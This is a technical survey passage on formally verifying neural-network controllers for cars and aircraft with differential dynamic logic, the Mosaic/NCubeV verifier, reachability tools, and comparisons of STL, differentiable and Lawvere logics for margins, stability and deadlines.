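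Teuber and colleagues prove the theorem for every system whose dL proof is about a loop of control and motion. The theorem assumes a correct monitor formula and an invariant, both in real arithmetic, and a sound verifier, meaning one that never misses a violation. The network must be feed-forward, so its output depends only on the current input. Its neurons may use most common activation functions, including ReLU and the sigmoid.

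Engineers train networks on a limited range of inputs, so the method also lets them restrict the proof to that range. They do this by adding a test to the motion, which discards every run that leaves the range. If the range for the car ends at 20 m/s, the proof doesn't cover a car that accelerates from 20 to 21 m/s. Something else, such as a speed limiter, has to keep the car from exceeding 20 m/s.

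### The condition for the car

With b = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.5, the network's outputs must lie between −5 and 2 and meet this condition:

for all d and v with v ≥ 0 and v² ≤ 10d: f(d, v) = −5, or d ≥ v²/10 + 1.4·(0.25 + 0.5v).

A network would rarely output exactly −5 by itself, but a last layer that raises every lower value to −5 solves this problem.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. At 20 m/s it demands full braking at every gap from 40 to 54.35 m, because it treats any other action like full acceleration. A finer envelope uses the chosen acceleration a instead:

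d ≥ v²/10 + (a/5 + 1)·(a/8 + v/2).

At 20 m/s, braking at 2.5 m/s² then requires a gap of only 44.84 m. A network that brakes at this rate when the gap is 45 m fails the first condition but can pass the second. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) recommends envelopes that permit as many safe actions as possible.

However, the finer formula can accept too small a gap when the car stops before the next decision. Suppose the car is 0.11 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s and the network brakes at 4 m/s². The formula requires a gap of only 0.1 m, but the car needs 0.125 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle. The formula uses the car's state after half a second, by which time constant acceleration would have returned the car to where it started. The real car stops after a quarter of a second. The envelope therefore needs a separate case for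 this situation, d ≥ v²/(−2a), and a dL proof would fail without it. Prebet and colleagues include such a case.

### How Mosaic handles the squares

Both conditions contain v², but the standard verifiers in 2024 accepted only linear conditions in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which breaks a condition with squares and any combination of "and" and "or" into queries that such verifiers can handle.

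Mosaic first adds linear approximations. For example, v² is never less than 20v − 100, its tangent at 10 m/s, so every state with v² ≤ 10d also satisfies d ≥ 2v − 10. The linear condition also allows some states that the quadratic one excludes. At 20 m/s, it allows a gap of 30 m, although the car needs 40 m to stop. Several linear pieces give a closer fit than one. Mosaic also keeps the original quadratic condition for later.

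It then divides the inputs into non-overlapping tiles, each with a list of all the outputs forbidden there. Writing out every combination of conditions would make the verifier analyse the same inputs many times. In one of the collision avoidance tests, there could have been up to 39 trillion combinations, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

An ordinary verifier searches each tile for violations. If it finds none, the tile needs no further checking, because the linear region includes every state that matters. A violation may be spurious, for example at 20 m/s and 35 m, where no control action can keep the car safe. But Mosaic can't ignore it, because a real violation may be nearby.

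The solution uses the fact that a ReLU network is a single linear function, plus a constant, wherever the same neurons are active. Around the violation, the car's network might compute 0.1d − 0.4v + 1. Mosaic gives a solver for real arithmetic the original quadratic condition over the whole region where this formula applies. The problem has only two unknowns, d and v, however many neurons the network has. Mosaic repeats this for each of the finitely many regions with a violation. Within the given range, it therefore reports the network as unsafe exactly when a real violation exists.

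In the worst case, the number of regions doubles with each neuron, and the solver's running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. Mosaic therefore suits controllers with a few numerical inputs better than networks that process camera images.

### Three tests from 2024

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V, later known as NCubeV. They first applied it to adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another that drives at constant speed. They tested networks with two or four layers of 64 neurons, and each analysis took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes. The larger network chose an unsafe action on about 3% of the inputs, and some of these led to crashes.

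They retrained the network twice, starting 13% of the training runs in the regions where N³V had found violations. The new network was safe except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake has to take over. The model allows acceleration and braking of up to 100, without units. In metres and seconds, that would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the result applies to a benchmark, not a realistic car.

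They also compared N³V with closed-loop tools, which analyse the network and the physics together for a limited time.

| Tool | Share of the states analysed | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | safe for 0.1 s | 711 s |
| JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR | 0.009% | no answer | – |
| N³V | 100%, apart from the exception above | safe for all time | 124 s |

The 0.1 s is the longest time between two decisions in this model. The comparison leaves out the human work of writing the envelope and proving it safe, which the closed-loop tools don't require, but that work only has to be done once for any number of networks. General-purpose solvers did no better. None of the six tested could decide whether the network was safe, and three were still running after 12 hours.

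The second test concerned airborne collision avoidance. The networks have six layers of 45 neurons and advise a pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Each advisory depends on the previous one. Teuber and colleagues reused an existing proof that an envelope for this problem is safe. They analysed encounters with an intruder in level flight, defining a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

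| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
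| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one case, the networks' advice changes from "climb" to "descend", and the aircraft collide six seconds later. The result for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact final check because the linear approximations alone gave spurious violations. The two positive results are also narrow. They exclude the advice "clear of conflict", and when the intruder was climbing or descending, the researchers found collisions even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

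In the third test, a network steered an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The airship didn't crash in 30,000 simulated time steps. Yet after 4.1 hours, N³V had found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and confirmed violations in 72 regions. Many of the other regions remain unconfirmed because the solver had only four seconds for each check. The simulation drew turbulence at random, so it rarely produced the gust sequences that cause a crash.

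### Reachability tools and barrier certificates

The closed-loop tools in the comparison use reachability analysis. They start with a set of states, such as all gaps from 45 to 46 m and all speeds from 19 to 20 m/s. They compute bounds on the network's outputs over this set, and then a new set that contains every state the car can reach by the next decision. They repeat this for each interval. If no set contains a collision, the system is safe for the time covered. The analysis needs no invariant or envelope, so it is useful for systems that nobody has yet analysed by hand. It can also show that a system reaches a goal in time, as CORA did for the gliding drone.

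Its weakness is that it computes sets larger than the true ones. Suppose the car always starts 1 m beyond its stopping distance, at a speed between 19 and 20 m/s, so the gap is between 37.1 and 41 m. The smallest box around these states also contains the state with a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 37.1 m, from which the car can't stop in time. The analysis therefore can't rule out a collision, although every real drive is safe. Actual tools use more flexible shapes than boxes, but their errors still accumulate. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) also notes that performance falls quickly as the system grows or the time limit increases.

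Reachability analysis could in principle guarantee safety for all time by showing that no drive ever leaves an invariant. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV on the cruise control. NNV needs regions with straight edges, so they removed the states near the curved edge of the invariant. The original network then passed for distances between 2 and 3, although it was known to be unsafe. The test had left out the states near the edge, where a wrong action is most likely to be unsafe.

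A barrier certificate guarantees safety for all time without a dL proof. It is a function B of the state with three properties: B is at most 0 in every starting state, B is positive in every unsafe state, and the system can never take B from 0 or below to a positive value. The system therefore never becomes unsafe. For a car that brakes fully, v² − 10d is such a function, and it is the car's invariant in another form.

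When no suitable function is known, researchers train a second network to act as B. The hard part is verifying that it has the three properties everywhere, and according to Teuber and colleagues, some studies skip this step. As of 2024, they knew of no verified continuous-time example beyond linear, single-layer controllers. In similar settings, no method with a guarantee for all time had handled more than 30 neurons, compared with 270 in their own collision avoidance test. They suggest using Mosaic to check barrier certificates too, since that also involves nonlinear conditions on a network. Unlike an envelope, a certificate learned for one controller may no longer be valid after the controller is retrained.

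### When the model and the world differ

Prebet and colleagues extended VerSAILLE in 2025 to a network that drives on a highway behind another car, which can brake or accelerate at any time. Their envelope requires the network's car to be able to stop behind the point where the other car would stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the network's car can brake at 5 m/s² or more, and the other car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The network's car may need 40 m to stop and the other car only 25 m, so the gap must exceed 15 m plus a car's length and an allowance for the time between decisions. The dL proof covers braking forces and reaction times that vary within set limits.

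Before they could verify a network, they found that the simulator didn't match its written specification. According to the specification, the action "brake" always slows the car. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" instead lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking set the target to 15 m/s, and the car accelerated. A safety proof based on the specification would not have shown that a network trained in this simulator was safe.

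They then trained a network that could brake directly. After 3.6 hours, NCubeV showed that it was still unsafe. They report 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment. In one that they describe in detail, braking would have prevented the collision. An improved second network was also unsafe. The verification also assumed that each of up to three further cars that the network can observe is faster than the car behind it.

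The formula M can also serve as the runtime monitor described earlier, which replaces a forbidden action with full braking. A shield instead picks the permitted action that the network ranks highest. If the network ranks accelerating first, coasting second and braking third, and only accelerating is unsafe, the monitor brakes but a shield coasts. Engineers can also use a shield during training.

Neither method helps if the physical model is wrong, so ModelPlex can also produce a formula that checks whether the car moves as the model predicts. For example, half a second of full braking should slow the car by 2.5 m/s. If it slows by only 1.5 m/s, the road is probably wet. But the warning may come too late, because a car at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m can no longer stop in time on such a road. In the highway study, the simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have turned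 the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, which leaves the shield active even when the car moves in ways the proof doesn't cover.

A mismatch is also possible in the software between the network and the brakes. Prebet and colleagues assume that this software correctly converts the network's scores for "brake", "idle" and "accelerate" into an acceleration. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* combines dL with a logic for Java, which could help to prove that the conversion is correct. Its rules have machine-checked soundness proofs, but the case study doesn't include a neural network.

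### Sensor errors and proofs that fit together

VerSAILLE's condition for the car assumes that the network receives the exact gap and speed. If each reading can be off by up to 0.1, the true gap may be 0.1 m smaller and the true speed 0.1 m/s higher than the network's inputs. At a reading of 20 m/s, the network must then brake fully unless the measured gap is at least 54.92 m, compared with 54.35 m for exact sensors. Even with these errors, the network doesn't need perturbation robustness, as long as it switches to full braking early enough.

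Daggitt and colleagues study a car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind can change by up to 1, and the position sensor can be off by up to 0.25. The network receives the new reading s₂ and the previous one s₁, and its output f(s₂, s₁) is added to the car's sideways velocity. The condition on the network is

if |s₁| ≤ 3.25 and |s₂| ≤ 3.25, then |f(s₂, s₁) + 2s₂ − s₁| < 1.25.

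These numbers come from the physics. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true positions at the two readings. Without steering or a change in the wind, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last, to 2p₂ − p₁. Its actual next position is therefore

p₃ = 2p₂ − p₁ + f(s₂, s₁) + the change in the wind.

Using readings instead of true positions changes 2p₂ − p₁ by at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the distance from the centre of the road is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3. The next reading is then at most 3.25. The condition therefore applies again, and the car stays within 3 units of the centre forever. The condition is linear, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

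VerSAILLE divides the work in the same way. One proof shows that the system is safe with any network that satisfies the condition, and a verifier shows that the actual network satisfies it. Daggitt and colleagues criticise VerSAILLE for connecting the two results only with a pen-and-paper argument. KeYmaera X and the network verifier each receive their own version of the condition, and no program checks that the versions agree, so a wrong sign or unit in one could go unnoticed.

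Their remedy, Vehicle, generates code for a theorem prover from the same condition as the training loss and verifier queries mentioned earlier. It originally supported only the prover Agda, but the 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind car safe in all four. The car model moves in discrete steps, but they also used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device described by differential equations. They believe this is the first safety proof in a general-purpose theorem prover for a continuous system with a neural controller.

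In 2024, Teuber and colleagues pointed out that Vehicle could pass on only linear properties in a fixed format, which would rule out the braking car's quadratic condition. The later Vehicle paper, which Teuber coauthored, allows any form of condition that some verifier supports, and names NCubeV as a verifier that accepts polynomials.

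## What each logic can say about continuous behaviour

A safety argument for a learned controller usually needs one logic for the motion and another for the network, because each covers only part of the requirement. The table compares four families of logic on eight typical requirements. The differentiable logics column includes quantitative linear logic. "Lawvere logics" are the logics of distances by Bacci and colleagues.

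| Requirement | Differentiable logics | Signal temporal logic (STL) | Lawvere logics | Differential dynamic logic (dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation robustness at a point | yes, with a search for the worst input | only for two runs joined into one signal | yes, for ReLU networks | yes, in real arithmetic |
| Lipschitz bound | yes, with a search over pairs of inputs | only for two runs joined into one signal | yes, as one sequent | yes, in real arithmetic |
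| Safety up to a time | for a fixed number of steps | yes, for one trajectory | for a fixed number of steps | yes, for all trajectories |
| Safety for ever | only through a condition derived elsewhere | yes, but no simulation can confirm it | only through a condition derived elsewhere | yes |
| Arrival by a deadline | for a fixed number of steps | yes, for one trajectory | for a fixed number of steps | yes, with a clock |
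| Stability | only through a Lyapunov function | no | only through a Lyapunov function | yes |
| A required safety margin | yes, with the surplus as a number | yes, with the surplus as a number | yes, but entailment only holds or fails | yes, but only true or false |
| A trade-off between two goals | yes, through the choice of "and" | only the worse goal counts | yes, as a weighted sum | only as an inequality |

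A formula in a differentiable logic can describe only a function's inputs and outputs. To express safety for 10 s, an engineer has to combine the network and twenty half-second steps of the motion into one function. The formula then needs an extra bound to cover the moments between readings, as does a margin computed from samples. STL formulas cover those moments too, and with an unbounded interval they can express safety at all future times. A simulation can refute "always d ≥ 0" over such an interval but can't confirm it, because every simulation ends.

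### Margins in the formula and margins as the verdict

dL contains real arithmetic, so its formulas can mention margins. If we replace d by d − m throughout the car's proof, we get a controller that always keeps m metres clear of the obstacle. For a car that brakes fully, "the gap never falls below m" is true exactly when

m ≤ d − v²/(2b).

The right-hand side is a formula for the margin of "always d ≥ 0" in this drive, and it holds for every starting state. With b = 5, it guarantees a margin of at least 5 m for every start with a gap of at least 45 m and a speed of at most 20 m/s. STL would compute the same 5 m, but only for the drive that starts at 45 m and 20 m/s.

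A dL formula is still only true or false. Suppose the car starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, and the brakes are slightly stronger or weaker than planned.

| Braking rate b (m/s²) | "The gap never falls below 0" | Margin | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.01 | true | 0.08 m | – |
| 5.00 | true | 0 m | – |
| 4.99 | false | −0.08 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 4.00 | false | −10 m | 8.9 m/s |

A 0.2% change in the brakes reverses the verdict but changes the margin by only 8 cm. A light bump and a serious crash also receive the same verdict. Capucci and colleagues consider it unreasonable for two almost identical networks to receive opposite verdicts, and their quantitative linear logic makes the verdict a number. Each proof rule defines how to combine the premises' values, and the value of a sequent is the supremum of the values of all its proofs.

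But that logic has no rule for differential equations. Any number describing the motion has to come from outside, for example from a simulated trajectory or from a reachability tool that shows the gap stays above 1.2 m. The logic can then calculate with the 1.2, but it can't derive it from d′ = −v. STL also works only on the signal that a simulator or sensor produces, not on the equation.

Margins change smoothly only while the controller makes the same decisions. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s accelerates fully for half a second if the gap to an obstacle is at least 54.35 m, and otherwise brakes fully. After that half second, it brakes fully in either case. The car stops 14.34 m short of the obstacle if the gap starts at 54.34 m, but exactly at the obstacle if it starts at 54.35 m. A 1 cm change in the starting gap therefore changes the margin by more than 14 m, although the verdict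 stays the same.

### Trading one goal against another

Numerical verdicts are most useful when a controller cannot meet every requirement. Suppose the car starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m and brakes at a constant rate u of at most 5 m/s². It should stop at least 2 m short of the obstacle and, for passenger comfort, brake at no more than 4 m/s². The margins of these goals are 43 − 200/u and 4 − u. Stopping in time requires u to be at least 4.65 m/s², so no braking rate meets both goals.

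dL can prove that, but it ranks no failed compromise above another. The quantitative logics do, and they choose differently:

| "And" | Best braking rate | Margin of the gap goal | Margin of the comfort goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the margins (STL) | 4.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Sum of the violations (DL2) | 4.65 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Sum of losses that can be negative (multiplicative "and") | 5 | 3 | −1 |

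Flinkow and colleagues define the multiplicative "and" of quantitative linear logic as addition, so a surplus on one goal can offset a deficit on the other. Here the total loss is −2, which would usually count as a success even though the car brakes too hard. If the roles were reversed, comfort could offset a collision. The additive "and" prevents this because its loss is never lower than that of its worst part.

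All three answers depend on the units, as with any mixed margins. In dL, the engineer has to write the trade-off between the goals into the formula, for example by requiring that every m/s² of excess braking add at least 4 m to the gap. Proving the formula verifies that trade-off but doesn't find a better one.

### Deadlines for every run

STL expresses a deadline directly, as in F_[0,5] (v ≤ 1), which means that the car slows to 1 m/s within 5 s. dL has no operator for deadlines, and its formula ⟨α⟩φ is too weak to guarantee one when the program α contains choices, because the formula is true if even one run meets the deadline.

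There is a way round this. Let the car move only while v > 1, by adding this condition to the domain of the differential equation, and start a clock t at 0. The formula

[d′ = −v, v′ = −b, t′ = 1 & v > 1] t < 5

means that any run that hasn't yet slowed to 1 m/s has lasted less than 5 s. It is true for full braking from 20 m/s, because the speed reaches 1 m/s after 3.8 s. With a deadline of 3 s it is false. For a controller with choices, the same domain and a clock that never resets go inside the loop. As with safety, a model that gets stuck satisfies the formula too, so this also needs a separate proof that the controller can always continue.

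### Stability as a formula

Stability concerns a system near a state of rest. A state of rest is stable if the system stays as close to it as we like, provided it starts close enough. It is attractive if the system also returns to it in the long run. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, write these definitions as dL formulas. If x = 0 is the state of rest, stability is

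∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x (‖x‖ < δ → [x′ = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε).

This formula combines quantifiers over real numbers with a statement about every moment of every motion. STL can express "always ‖x‖ < 0.5" for one trajectory, but it has no way to choose δ after ε or to range over all starting states. Attractivity also needs a program operator inside another. For every ε, the system must reach a state from which it always stays within ε:

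∀ε > 0 ⟨x′ = f(x)⟩[x′ = f(x)] ‖x‖ < ε.

As an example, suppose the car should come to rest 5 m before the obstacle. Let y be its distance past that point, so that y is negative before it and the gap is 5 − y. A continuous controller sets the acceleration to −y − v. For simplicity, the car may reverse and has no limits on its acceleration. Its equations are

y′ = v, v′ = −y − v.

These are also Tan and Platzer's equations for a pendulum with friction that swings through small angles. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is positive away from the state of rest and doesn't increase over time. For the car it is

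L = y²/2 + ((y + v)² + v²)/4, with the rate of change L′ = −(y² + v²)/2.

Let r be the distance from the state of rest, so r² = y² + v². Then L lies between r²/4 and r². If a car starts at distance r₀, L is initially at most r₀². L never rises, so r²/4 ≤ r₀² at all later times, and r never exceeds 2r₀. Choosing δ = ε/2 therefore proves stability. The same bound also gives a safety property. A car that starts less than 2.5 from its state of rest never gets as far as 5 from it, so it never reaches the obstacle.

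L also shrinks quickly, because L′ is at most −L/2. This gives the stronger bound r ≤ 2r₀·e^(−t/4), which makes the state of rest exponentially stable. A car that starts at distance 2.4 is within 0.24 of its state of rest after 12 s. Without the term −v in the controller, the car would oscillate forever at the same r, so its state of rest would still be stable but not attractive.

A differentiable logic can express the conditions on L, which are comparisons over a region of states, but not the definition of stability. Training can then shape L, or the controller, to satisfy these conditions, and a network verifier can check the result. Stability follows from the conditions by a theorem outside the logic. The margin by which the conditions hold shrinks close to the state of rest. At a distance of 0.01, L′ is only −0.00005, so small numerical errors can hide a violation.

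Tan and Platzer prove the stability formula itself in KeYmaera X, not just the conditions on L, because those conditions change subtly between versions of stability. They show by counterexample that a textbook's suggested rule for the stability of sets of states fails when the set is unbounded. Their paper covers systems that follow one differential equation, so it doesn't apply directly to a network that changes its output every half second.

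### Comparing two runs

Perturbation robustness relates two runs. For the whole car, it could mean that two drives with almost the same start always stay close together. No STL formula about single trajectories can express this. Suppose one system has only one possible drive, which starts at 45 m and brakes, and another has only one, which starts at 45.05 m and coasts. Each is trivially robust, since it has no second drive to compare. A system that allows both drives isn't robust, because they start only 5 cm apart and one stops while the other crashes. A system satisfies an STL formula if each of its drives does. Any formula that holds for both single-drive systems therefore also holds for the combined one, so no formula can be true of exactly the robust systems.

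One remedy is to join two drives into one signal with the values d₁, v₁, d₂ and v₂. The formula "always |d₁ − d₂| ≤ 0.5" then has an ordinary margin. A search can look for the pair of drives with the lowest margin. HyperSTL, an extension of STL, instead adds quantifiers over trajectories to the language.

In dL, one differential equation can describe both cars. Suppose they brake fully from 20 and 20.1 m/s, with gaps of 45 and 44.9 m. The speed difference v₁ − v₂ changes at the rate −b + b = 0, so it stays at −0.1 m/s. The difference between the gaps therefore grows by 0.1 m each second and is at most 0.5 m during the 4 s when both cars are moving. The proof doesn't require solving the equation for either car. Nested operators can express another kind of comparison. The formula [first car]⟨second car⟩φ means that for every run of the first car, the second has some run that ends with φ true.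 *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (2019) extends dL for relations between systems.

The Lawvere logics are strongest here because they take distance as basic. The bound r ≤ 2r₀ from the stability proof becomes the sequent 2r₀ ⊢ r, which the cut rule combines with the Lipschitz bound of a network that takes the state as input. The Lawvere logic handles the arithmetic of distances, using the bound proved in dL as its only fact about the motion.

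### Answers with a little slack

Many exact questions about continuous systems are undecidable, for instance when their arithmetic contains sines and cosines. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that a large class of them can be answered if the user allows some slack δ > 0, such as 1 cm. The algorithm then returns either that the formula is true or that a strengthened version, in which every comparison has to hold with δ to spare, is false. This property is called δ-decidability. All variables must range over bounded intervals, but the functions can include sines, exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations.

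For the car, the formula "always d ≥ 0" is true if the margin is at least 0, and the strengthened version is true if the margin is at least 1 cm. A computer can approximate the margin as closely as we like, but we cannot tell from any finite approximation whether it is exactly 0 or very slightly below. With slack, an error of less than 0.5 cm is small enough. If the computed margin is above 0.5 cm, the actual margin is positive and the formula is true. Otherwise, the actual margin is below 1 cm and the strengthened version is false. If the actual margin is between 0 and 1 cm, both answers are correct and the algorithm may give either.

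This method uses a margin to reach a yes-or-no answer. It treats quantifiers the same way, so "for all" over a bounded region becomes a minimum and "there exists" becomes a maximum. Its weakness is that the strengthened version can be false even when there is no collision, so a car that always stops 5 mm short may fail the test. A smaller slack would give the right answer for that car, though it would usually take more computation, but it would not help when the margin is exactly 0.

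*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* restricts dL instead of choosing a number. Claims must use strict inequalities, such as d > 0, and assumptions must use non-strict ones, such as v ≤ 20. A claim can then be robustly true, robustly false or undetermined. When the gap d is exactly 0, "d > 0" is undetermined because an arbitrarily small change could make it true or false. Controllers in this fragment can't test whether a sensor reading exactly equals a value, but no real controller can either. In return, every true formula stating that a system can reach a goal has a proof that a computer can find, even if the system runs for an unlimited time.

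Safety proofs are harder because induction must also cover starting states that have no distance from the unsafe states. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) illustrates this with a cart that must stay between −2 and 2. The cart chooses a speed of at most 1 every half second, and when it is below −1 or above 1 it must head back at speed 1. Induction has to cover every state where the invariant holds, including the position −2. A cart at −2 moves inwards immediately, but a method that requires some distance from the unsafe states at every moment can't prove this step, because the cart starts with none.

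Platzer and Qian therefore require only that the system start in a safe state and be strictly inside the safe region at every later moment. Equivalently, the system must stay safe under some disturbance that grows from zero, with a size of at most εtⁿ. For example, when a car parked with its back against a wall pulls away, a constant disturbance could push it into the wall at the first instant, but one that starts at zero and grows slowly enough could not.

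They show that dL can prove every safety property that is robust in this sense when the differential equations are polynomial, the sets of states are bounded and there is a time limit. For a short initial period, the proof uses exact algebra and Taylor polynomials to show that the system moves away from the unsafe states. After that, the system is far enough from them that accurate numerical approximations are enough. They also give an algorithm that, for any chosen disturbance, either produces a dL proof or correctly reports that the system isn't robustly safe under that disturbance. The time limit applies to one round of control and motion, so induction can extend the result to unlimited time.

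The braking car's invariant, v² ≤ 2bd, isn't robust even in this sense. If v² = 2bd at the start, full braking keeps the two sides equal, so the car stays on the boundary of the safe region. dL can still prove this case with the differential invariant, but the guarantee would fail if the brakes delivered any less than b. If the invariant assumes b = 4.9 and the brakes deliver 5, then 9.8d − v² grows at the rate 0.2v, so the car moves inwards from the boundary until it stops.

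### Combined logics

*A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems* (Ahmad and Jeannin, 2021) adds STL's timed "always" and "eventually" operators to dL. Its formula [α]F_[0,5] (v ≤ 1) requires every sufficiently long run of the program α to slow to 1 m/s within 5 s. The paper's example is a car whose traction control must slow its skidding wheels within 1 to 5 s.

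The main difficulty is that the deadline applies to the whole program rather than to each part. The proof rules measure how long each part takes and shift the interval for the next part accordingly. If the car coasts for 1 s before it brakes, 4 s remain, which is enough because braking from 20 m/s takes 3.8 s. If it coasts for 1.5 s, only 3.5 s remain and it misses the deadline. Applying the rules repeatedly removes the temporal operators and leaves ordinary dL formulas.

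Unlike STL, Ahmad and Jeannin's logic can prove properties of all runs, but its verdicts are only true or false, so it doesn't measure the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. It also lacks "until" and nested temporal operators. Ahmad and Jeannin prove completeness, relative to formulas about differential equations, only for programs without loops, and they leave implementation to future work.

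Runs that end before the interval does don't count, so a formula can be true only because no run is long enough to test it. In the car's model, the speed can't fall below 0, so the motion of a fully braking car ends after 4 s. If the program contains nothing else, no run lasts 5 s, and even "the gap stays above 1,000 m for 5 s" counts as true. To avoid this, the model needs an extra phase in which the car stands still.

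Other work defines numerical measures for hybrid programs outside the logic. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) does this for systems whose sensors an attacker manipulates. For the car, one such measure would be how much stopping margin it loses. If an attacker makes the gap look 2 m longer than it is, a controller that would have stopped 3 m short may stop only 1 m short. A true-or-false formula with a variable for the size of the attack can express this, so the logic doesn't have to change.

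*Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic* (2021) covers systems with random disturbances, where it is natural to measure the probability of a safe run. This probability doesn't measure the safety margin, however. A car that always stops 1 cm short of an obstacle and one that always stops 10 m short are both safe with probability 1.

The version of dL in KeYmaera X has no numerical verdicts, and neither Ahmad and Jeannin's logic nor the robust fragment adds them. They would be easy to define. The value of [α]φ could be the lowest margin of φ over all runs of α, and the value of ⟨α⟩φ could be the highest. The axioms for sequences and choices would carry over, with "and" interpreted as the minimum. But this would add little to what dL can already express, because the value of [α] d ≥ 0 would be the largest m for which [α] d ≥ m is true.

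A soft version, in which every run contributes to the gradient, would be more useful for training. It would have to average over infinitely many runs. If it lost the cut rule, as Capucci's soft quantifiers do, a proof could no longer use one result about the motion to derive the next.
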